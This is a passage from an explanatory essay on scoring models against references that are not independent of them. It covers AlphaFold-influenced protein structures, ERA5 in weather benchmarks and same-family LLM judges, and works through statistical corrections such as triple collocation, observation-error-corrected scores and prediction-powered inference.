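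Experimental references can also depend on a model's predictions. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* describes how researchers use AlphaFold2 to solve structures. X-ray crystallography records how strongly a crystal scatters the rays in each direction but loses their phases, which are also needed to map the molecule. Researchers often take starting phases from a similar structure, but they can use a prediction instead. If the measurements are weak, part of the prediction may remain in the final structure, much as part of the first guess remains in a weather analysis.

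Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5 percent of the structures added to the Protein Data Bank in 2024, and 38.7 percent of those from cryo-electron microscopy, belong to papers citing AlphaFold2. A citation does not prove that a prediction helped solve the structure. Sun and colleagues also compared X-ray structures on R-free, which measures how well a structure fits diffraction data that crystallographers left out when refining it. Among structures with equally sharp raw data, those linked to AlphaFold2 fitted as well as the others.

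That is reassuring, but a structure that fits well overall could still contain an inherited error in one flexible loop. Most methods in the 2024 round used some version of AlphaFold, so such errors would favour many contestants. Assessors can check for them by comparing both the predictions and the experimental structure with the raw measurements. The cryo-electron microscopy assessor did so in 2024 and suggested possible improvements to three of the experimental structures.

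For 2026 the organisers sought cases on which deep learning had done badly, such as antibodies bound to their targets. This is a sensible way to encourage progress, but the average result will make deep learning look weaker than it is on ordinary proteins.

### ECMWF's AI Weather Quest

The AI Weather Quest is also prospective, but its main reference is not independent. Since August 2025, teams have submitted weekly forecasts for the third and fourth weeks ahead. ECMWF (2026) reports more than 45 teams from over 20 countries in the first year. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, the organisers score forecasts against the first release of ERA5, except for tropical storms, which they score against an archive of observed storm tracks. They also compare forecasts with IMERG and another rainfall dataset, but these comparisons do not affect the rankings.

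The live format prevents leakage, but a model trained on ERA5 can still benefit from repeating ERA5's recurring errors. The forecast format limits this benefit. Teams forecast the probability that a week's value will fall into each fifth of the historical range, and ERA5 supplies both the boundaries of the fifths and the outcome. If ERA5 is always 2 degrees too cold in a valley, the boundaries are too cold by the same amount, and the week still lands in the right fifth. The long lead time limits the benefit further, because the forecasts' own errors outweigh the errors they share with ERA5. Rainfall is the most likely exception, because ERA5's rainfall errors vary from week to week.

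### References for language models

Language models have no thermometer, but some of their tasks have answers that don't depend on any model's judgement.

For programming tasks, a benchmark can run the submitted code against tests that the contestant has not seen. SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, gives a model a real software project and a description of a needed change. It then tests whether the new behaviour is correct and existing features still work. Some of its tasks come from companies' private code, which reduces the risk of leakage.

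Tests cover only what their writers thought of. A 2025 project called UTBoost added tests to the original SWE-bench and found 345 submissions that had passed despite being wrong. A test can also reject a correct solution that differs from the original programmer's. As programmers rely more on coding assistants, some of the tests may come from a contestant's own model family, so benchmark builders should record who or what wrote them.

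Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a mathematical proof mechanically, so a wrong proof cannot pass by being persuasive. But they don't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, which a person or a model has to translate. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a careless translation can make a problem trivial or impossible. A 2025 review of miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, found mismatches between the formal and ordinary wording in more than half of them. If a model does the translating, other models in its family may find its misreadings easier to work with.

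Future events can also supply answers. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models for the probability of events that have not happened yet. This prevents memorisation and needs no judge, but results arrive slowly, and many questions depend on the same election or market. For open prediction-market questions, the benchmark temporarily uses the current market price as the answer. Until those questions resolve, a model that copies the market will score well whether or not the market is right.

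Finally, experts can write questions and keep some of them private. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 2,500 public questions and a private set for detecting models that have overfitted to the public ones. It includes only questions that leading models of the time failed, which puts those models and their relatives at a disadvantage. An OpenAI model compares each response with the expert's answer, but the answers are short, which leaves little room for bias. Experts also make mistakes, and the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence. The private questions are not fully private either, because testing a model through its developer's servers sends them to that developer.

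### How many measurements are enough?

Independent measurements are often noisy, so a benchmark needs many of them to separate two good systems. Suppose system A has a true RMSE of 1.00 and system B has 0.98, a difference of 2 percent. For each case, let $d$ be A's squared error minus B's, both measured against the reference. The number of independent cases needed is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\bar d^{\,2}},$$

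where $\bar d$ is the average of $d$. The constants allow a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference when there is none and give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one.

Noise that is unrelated to both systems leaves the average of $d$ at 1.00² − 0.98² = 0.0396 but increases its variance. If all the errors are normally distributed with an average of zero, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = 2V_A^2 + 2V_B^2 - 4C^2,$$

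where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the two mean square errors against the reference, and $C$ is the covariance of the two measured errors. With reference noise of 1.00 and a correlation of 0.9 between the systems' true errors, $V_A$ is 2.00, $V_B$ is 1.96 and $C$ is 1.88. The variance is then about 1.52, and the benchmark needs about 7,600 cases.

| Typical size of the reference's noise | Cases needed if the systems' errors are unrelated | Cases needed if their correlation is 0.9 |
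|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19,200 | 3,700 |
| 1.00 (same as A's error) | 58,500 | 7,600 |
| 2.00 (twice A's error) | 176,000 | 19,400 |

Two good forecasts of the same weather usually make similar errors, so the last column is more realistic for weather models. Noise twice as large as the forecast's error is plausible for wind in difficult terrain, as at the Norwegian stations.

A thousand stations deliver 7,600 readings in less than eight hours, but readings from stations under the same weather system are not independent. If the values of $d$ at any two of the thousand stations have an average correlation of just 0.01, the readings from one hour count as only 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.01) = 91 independent ones. The benchmark would then need about 84 separate forecasts, spaced far enough apart for the weather to change. With ten thousand stations, the readings from one hour would still count as only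 99 independent ones, so adding days helps far more than adding stations.

CASP can't collect cases on that scale. In 2024 it had 54 test units for single proteins. Suppose two groups' average scores are 90.0 and 91.8, a 2 percent difference, and the gap between them varies from protein to protein with a standard deviation of 8 points. CASP would need about 155 proteins to detect the difference.

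When answers are marked right or wrong, the number of questions needed to detect a lead depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. If that happens on 20 percent of the questions, detecting a lead of 2 percentage points takes about 3,900 questions, more than the 2,500 public ones in Humanity's Last Exam. If a tenth of the answer key is also wrong in ways unrelated to either model, both models will usually be marked wrong on those questions, so the lead shrinks to 1.8 points and detecting it takes about 4,350 questions. But if the weaker model is related to whoever wrote the key and repeats a fifth of the wrong answers, it gains 2 points, which cancels the better model's lead however many questions the benchmark has.

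## What can be done when no independent reference exists?

Some tasks have no direct measurement and no budget for experts, so a benchmark has to use references that may be related to the contestants. Statisticians and benchmark builders have several methods for such cases, each of which replaces the missing independent reference with an assumption about how errors are related. The results are only as reliable as that assumption.

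### Several references and a range of ranks

The simplest method is to score every contestant against every available reference and report its best and worst rank. This was one of the remedies suggested in the camera pose experiment, where Active Search would range from first to last, so its rank is weak evidence of its accuracy. GraphCast's rank is stronger evidence because it generally came first for pressure and wind against both ERA5 and the IFS analysis.

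Switching from one reference to another, such as from ERA5 to the IFS analysis, does not reveal an error that both share. Suppose two references share an error that is typically 0.5 degrees, and each also has an unrelated error that is typically 0.3 degrees. They typically differ by √(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.42 degrees, but each is wrong by √(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.58 degrees.

References with different names often share a source. In *Uncertainty propagation in observational references to climate model scales*, Bellprat, Massonnet and colleagues compared four records of sea surface temperature in the part of the Pacific used to track El Niño. Two of the records use the same archive of measurements made at sea, and two use the same type of satellite instrument. The records typically differed by about 0.1 degrees. Climate modellers often treat such a spread as the uncertainty of the reference, which assumes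 all the records are equally likely to be right. Bellprat and colleagues say this assumption is known to be flawed, and cite an earlier study in which the spread underestimated the uncertainty by a third.

They also estimated the uncertainty from one record's own error estimates, which average 0.22 degrees per grid cell in this region. If those errors are correlated only within 100 km and one day, they nearly cancel in a monthly average over the region, leaving 0.007 degrees. If they are correlated over 1,000 km and ten days, 0.076 degrees remain, about ten times as much.

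In *Uncertainties in the observational reference*, a study of seasonal forecasts, Ramon, Lledó and colleagues (2023) warn against choosing one reference arbitrarily. They recommend ensemble reanalyses, which supply several versions of the past atmosphere. This helps with random errors, but the versions come from the same forecast model and will share most of its systematic errors. A benchmark should therefore count references by origin, treating five versions of one reanalysis as closer to one reference than to five.

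### Barring a family from its own score

When models grade the answers, benchmark builders can exclude judges related to the model being graded. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system that ranks language models for a particular task without human labels. A "teacher" model writes the questions, the contestants answer them, and judges from several companies score the answers from 0 to 1. For each contestant, the system can drop every judge made by that contestant's company and average the remaining scores.

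They also measured the judges' family bias with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose an OpenAI judge gives an OpenAI model 0.80 and a rival 0.60, while the other judges give them 0.75 and 0.62 on average. The gap is 0.20 for the OpenAI judge and 0.13 for the others, so the estimated bias is 0.07. A judge's general strictness doesn't affect the result, because it lowers both scores equally.

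The experiment used GPT-4o mini as both judge and contestant, included judges from Anthropic and Google for comparison, and covered 40 questions in each of three fields. The estimated bias was +0.04 for clinical reasoning, with a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 0.08, and −0.04 for both legal analysis and drug interactions. Dropping related judges changed no model's score by more than 0.016 and did not change any ranking.

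These results are reassuring but limited. The three contestants were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B, so only one came from outside OpenAI. If GPT-3.5 Turbo served as the rival, a general preference for OpenAI models would cancel out and go unnoticed. The contestants also differed a lot in quality in most fields, and a small bias rarely changes the ranking of models that are far apart.

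Dropping judges can itself introduce an error, because the same panel no longer scores every contestant. Suppose the OpenAI judge scores every model 0.09 lower than the other two judges do. All three judges score Llama, so its average falls by 0.03, while the OpenAI models' averages are unaffected because the OpenAI judge doesn't score them. Builders can avoid this by first subtracting each judge's average strictness, or by using only judges unrelated to every contestant.

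The method assumes that judges from different companies make different mistakes. That assumption fails if one company trains its model on another's outputs, or if both train on much the same text. Apartsin and Aperstein tested a related weakness in an optional feature that gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel. When they added six judges that scored at random to four working ones, the weighted scores still correlated at 0.25 with an independent measure of quality, while the plain average's correlation fell to 0.16. But when they added five judges that all shared one error, those five formed the consensus and received all the weight, which reversed the ranking.

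They argue that using several companies makes such a coalition unlikely. The PRIMEAPE results give less cause for confidence, since judges from different developers shared many of their apparent errors and agreed about as often as judges from the same family. In *CoEval*'s test on science questions with known answers, the judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave identical verdicts on every item. The verdicts were mostly right, with a correlation of 0.86 with the correct marks, but using three judges was no better than using one because their votes were identical.

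Apartsin and Aperstein also apply the rule only to judges and give no equivalent for the teacher, although models in the translation experiment had an advantage on texts they had written even when a separate program did the grading. A stricter design would also score each contestant only on questions its own family did not write.

### Three sources with independent errors

If three sources measure the same thing and their errors are unrelated, one can estimate each source's error without knowing the true value. Physicists developed this method to compare atomic clocks and called it the *three-cornered hat*. Earth scientists use a similar method called *triple collocation*, which also corrects for slight differences in scale between the sources.

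Write the sources as $x_1 = T + e_1$, $x_2 = T + e_2$ and $x_3 = T + e_3$. The truth drops out of the differences, so

$$(x_1 - x_2)(x_1 - x_3) = (e_1 - e_2)(e_1 - e_3) = e_1^2 - e_1e_2 - e_1e_3 + e_2e_3.$$

If the errors are unrelated and average zero, the last three terms also average zero over many cases. That leaves

$$E[(x_1 - x_2)(x_1 - x_3)] = E[e_1^2],$$

the mean square error of source 1. The table gives four made-up temperatures. The truth is included only to check the answer.

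| Truth | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $(x_1 - x_2)(x_1 - x_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 22 | 21 | −1 × 0 = 0 |
| 22 | 23 | 20 | 21 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| 18 | 17 | 20 | 17 | −3 × 0 = 0 |
| 24 | 23 | 22 | 25 | 1 × −2 = −2 |

The products average 1, so the estimated RMSE of source 1 is 1 degree. This is correct, because source 1 is off by exactly 1 degree every time. The same calculation gives 2 degrees for source 2 and 1 degree for source 3. The errors in this example are designed to cancel exactly, but real data need many cases for errors to cancel.

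Now suppose sources 1 and 2 share errors, as ERA5 and the IFS analysis probably do, and source 3 is a set of weather stations. The term $e_1e_2$ no longer averages zero. It makes the two related sources look too accurate, and the same amount is added to the mean square error of the unrelated one. If the true RMSEs are 0.6, 0.5 and 1.2 degrees, the estimates depend on the correlation between the two analyses' errors:

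| Source | True RMSE | Estimate with correlation 0 | Estimate with correlation 0.7 | Estimate with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| IFS analysis | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | none (mean square of −0.02) |
| Stations | 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.31 |

A negative mean square is impossible, so a user who gets one can tell that something is wrong. At a correlation of 0.7 there is no such sign, and the IFS analysis looks more than twice as accurate as it is.

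Rieckh and Anthes (2018), in *Evaluating two methods of estimating error variances using simulated data sets*, added artificial errors to a year of humidity data to test how correlated errors affect estimates made from three sources. When the errors of two sources had a correlation of 0.45, the method underestimated the mean square error of one by a third and of the other by 60 percent, and overestimated that of the unrelated source by a third. At a correlation of 0.71, one of the related sources appeared to have no error.

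With four sources, users can check the assumption that errors are unrelated by estimating each source's error from different sets of three. Anthes and Rieckh (2018), in *Estimating observation and model error variances using multiple data sets*, did this for humidity, temperature and a related quantity over four Pacific islands in 2007. They used weather balloons, satellite measurements, the American GFS model and the reanalysis ERA-Interim, ERA5's predecessor. The different sets gave similar estimates, and they conclude that the errors were nearly unrelated. ERA-Interim had the smallest estimated error.

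This check would catch an error shared by only two sources, but it can miss one shared by all four. If every pair of errors has the same average product $c$, every combination gives a mean square error that is too low by $c$, so the estimates agree but are all wrong. The sources in this study were connected: ERA-Interim had assimilated both the balloon and the satellite data, and the satellite humidity values relied on temperatures from GFS in one version and on ERA-Interim profiles in the other. Anthes and Rieckh argue that the effect was small because a reanalysis uses many other observations. They also found that the relationship between the satellite data and GFS changed little after GFS began to assimilate the satellite data in May 2007. Even so, shared errors would make ERA-Interim look better than it is.

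Representativeness error can also make the sources' errors correlated. A balloon samples a line through the air, whereas the other three sources represent averages over about 100 km. Because all three miss small-scale variation, the method counts that variation as error in the balloon. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021) notes that three sources always differ in the area or period they represent, so some correlation between the errors of at least two should be expected. *Triple Collocation Analysis for Two Error-Correlated Datasets* adapts the method to two sources with correlated errors, and in most of its simulations the strength of the correlation made little difference to the results. Users of this version have to know which two sources have correlated errors, and the third must still be independent of both.

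A benchmark can also apply the method to the contestants. Contestants A and B in the earlier example had true RMSEs of 1.2 and 1.0, but A scored better against the reference, 1.04 to 1.17, because it shared the reference's errors. If we add a third source that is unrelated to the reference and both contestants, A's estimated mean square error is 1.44 − 0.36 = 1.08 and B's is 1.00. The RMSEs are then 1.04 and 1.00, so B leads. A's mean square error is still underestimated, but by half as much, because the shared error is subtracted once instead of twice. A large enough shared error would still put A ahead.

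### Correcting a score for error in the reference

If the size of the reference's error is known, for example from an instrument's specifications or from triple collocation, scores can be corrected for it. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) shows how to correct a score so that on average it equals the score against the truth. Without a correction, noise can favour forecasts with too much spread, as described earlier, and it can hide real progress if the quality of the readings changes over time.

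For a forecast in the form of a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the logarithmic score (lower is better, leaving out a constant) is $\log \sigma + (y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$, where $y$ is the reading. If the readings have an error with variance $\omega^2$, unrelated to the truth or the forecast, the squared miss is too large by $\omega^2$ on average. Ferro's corrected score subtracts it:

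$$\log \sigma + \frac{(y - \mu)^2 - \omega^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the true temperature varies around the forecast mean with a spread of 2 degrees, and the thermometer adds an error with a spread of 1.5 degrees. The readings then have a spread of 2.5 degrees.

| Forecast | Average score, uncorrected | Average score, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spread of 2 | 1.47 | 1.19 |
| Excessive spread of 2.5 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

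The forecast with too much spread wins without the correction and loses with it.

Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, instead calculate the expected score against the truth, given the reading. This requires knowing how the true value usually varies as well as the size of the error. Suppose the true temperature averages 10 degrees with a variance of 4, and a thermometer whose error has a variance of 1 reads 15. Since 15 is unusually high, part of the excess is probably error, and the best estimate of the truth is 14, with a remaining variance of 0.8. For a forecast of 13, the expected squared miss is (14 − 13)² + 0.8 = 1.8, while Ferro's correction gives (15 − 13)² − 1 = 3.

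Both methods give the same average score over many cases, but Naveau and Bessac proved that their score never varies more from case to case than the other, so a benchmark usually needs fewer cases to tell two forecasts apart. Their method also requires an assumption about the usual range of true values. If that range comes from ERA5, the score again depends on a related reference.

Neither correction removes the advantage of a contestant related to the reference, because both treat the reference's error as noise unrelated to the forecast. In the contest between A and B, subtracting the reference's mean square error of 0.36 from both scores gives 0.72 for A and 1.00 for B. A still wins, and its score is even further below its true value of 1.44.

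For a forecast scored against its own analysis, the correction can have the wrong sign. In the earlier thermometer example, the squared score was 0.64 and the analysis error 0.36. Adding them gives the true value of 1.00, but the correction subtracts the analysis error and gives 0.28. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* did not correct for errors in ERA5 and the IFS analysis, and calls for further work with similar methods. For learned models, that work would have to estimate the error the model shares with the reference as well as the reference's own error.

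### Many silver labels and a few gold ones

Benchmark builders can often afford a few hundred expert labels but not ten thousand. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a few expert labels with many labels from a model. The model labels every item, and the method uses the expert labels to estimate and correct for the model's average error. Survey statisticians have long used the same idea under the name *difference estimator*.

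Let $f$ be the silver label and $Y$ the gold label. There are $n$ items with both labels and $N$ others with only the silver one. The estimate of the average gold label is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big),$$

where $\tilde X_i$ are the items without gold labels and $X_i$ those with them. The second term is the silver labels' average error. The 95 percent confidence interval is

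$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the difference between the two labels, and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the silver labels.

Suppose a model judge marks 10,000 of a contestant's answers and passes 77 percent. Experts and the judge both mark another 400, of which the judge passes 312 and the experts pass 280. The judge passes 44 answers that the experts fail, and fails 12 that the experts pass. It therefore overstates the pass rate by (44 − 12)/400, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 77 − 8 = 69 percent. The variance of the difference between the judge's and the experts' marks on each answer is 56/400 − 0.08² = 0.134.

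| Labels used | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 silver only | 77.0% | ±0.8 points |
| 400 gold only | 70.0% | ±4.5 points |
| Both | 69.0% | ±3.7 points |

The silver labels alone give a narrow interval around a wrong estimate. Combining them with the gold labels gives the precision of about 600 gold labels, which saves roughly 200 expert judgements. The saving is modest because the judge disagreed with the experts on 14 percent of answers.

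A very inaccurate judge could make the combined interval wider than the interval from the gold labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a later version that multiplies the silver labels by a weight $\lambda$ in both terms. At $\lambda = 0$ the method ignores the silver labels, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the original method. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with a suitable weight the interval is never wider than the one from gold labels alone. The best weight in this example is about 0.7, which narrows the interval to ±3.4 points.

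This method can remove family bias if experts label answers from every contestant and each contestant's score is corrected separately. Suppose the judge is related to contestant A and overrates it by 8 points, but overrates contestant B by only 2. If the judge gives A 77 percent and B 74, the corrected scores are 69 and 72. Subtracting the average correction of 5 points from both scores would leave A ahead. Even with separate corrections, 400 expert labels per contestant would be too few to show that B is better. If B's interval is as wide as A's and the errors are unrelated, the 3-point difference has an interval of about ±5 points.

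The gold items have to be a random sample of the items being scored. This is easy to arrange for a set of answers but not for the atmosphere. If we treated ERA5 as the silver labels and station readings as the gold ones, the correction would describe ERA5's errors where there are stations and could be badly wrong over the ocean. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to certain cases where the gold and scored items differ, but not to places about which the gold labels carry no information.

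The silver labels also have to come from a model that did not train on these gold labels. Otherwise the model will match the gold labels unusually well, which makes its average error look too small. And the experts have to label from scratch instead of correcting the model's draft.

Many live rankings of language models break another assumption by using earlier votes to choose which pair of models to show people next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that sampling does not depend on the votes, and proposes a version that allows it to.

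### Limits from partial knowledge

Sometimes people know that certain items belong together without knowing the right label for any of them. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2021), in *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation*, use such knowledge to test programs that sort malware into families. They use a fingerprint of each file's metadata to group files that are almost certainly variants of the same program. If a classifier gives different labels to files in one group, at least some of those labels are wrong.

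Suppose there are 100 files in 20 groups of five, and in six of the groups a classifier gives three files one label and two files another. At least 12 labels must be wrong, so its accuracy is at most 88 percent. If up to three files might be in the wrong group, the limit rises to 91 percent. Allowing for more grouping mistakes raises the limit equally for every classifier, so their ranking by it doesn't change. Joyce and colleagues used this method and found evidence that overfitting to the test data may have inflated the published results of AVClass, a popular malware labelling tool.

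The limit is one-sided, because a classifier that gives a whole group the same wrong label passes the test. The grouping also has to be independent of the contestants, since a classifier that relies on the same fingerprint as the grouping would rarely split a group.

### What a benchmark should disclose

None of these methods is much use to readers who don't know which systems are related. A benchmark should therefore publish at least the following, here with examples from earlier sections:

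| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Who or what produced the reference | ERA5, computed by ECMWF with a 2016 version of the IFS |
| Which contestants are related to it, and how | GraphCast trained on ERA5; the IFS is a newer version of the model behind ERA5 |
| Where a related model selected or filtered items | Builders discarded station readings that were too far from ERA5 |
| Scores and ranks under each reference | The IFS came last against ERA5 and first against Norwegian stations |
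| Scores with and without related items | GLM-5.1 scored 50.3% on all tasks and 46.4% without its own family's tasks |

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) nearly does this for the second item. It lists the training data, training years and fine-tuning data of ten learned weather models, along with the first year on which each can fairly be tested. All ten trained mainly on ERA5. The list is meant to rule out leakage, but it also shows that ERA5 would not be an independent reference for any of the ten.

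If builders report scores without items from a contestant's own model family, they should remove the same items for every contestant. For example, they should not remove GLM's tasks from GLM-5.1's score alone. A table of every contestant's score on each family's tasks would let readers exclude any family. Datasets that mark each label as expert or machine-made should also mark the labels that an expert corrected from a model's draft.

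If one system produced the whole reference, every item depends on that system, but benchmark builders can still separate the cases it influenced most. For ERA5, this would mean reporting separate scores for well-observed and poorly observed regions. If a learned model's lead over the IFS is much larger in the poorly observed regions, part of that lead may come from ERA5's errors, although the model may also just be better there.

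Each score should come with the number of items it is based on, because removing items whose reference answers come from a contestant's model family can leave few. With 100 items left, a score near 50 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points.
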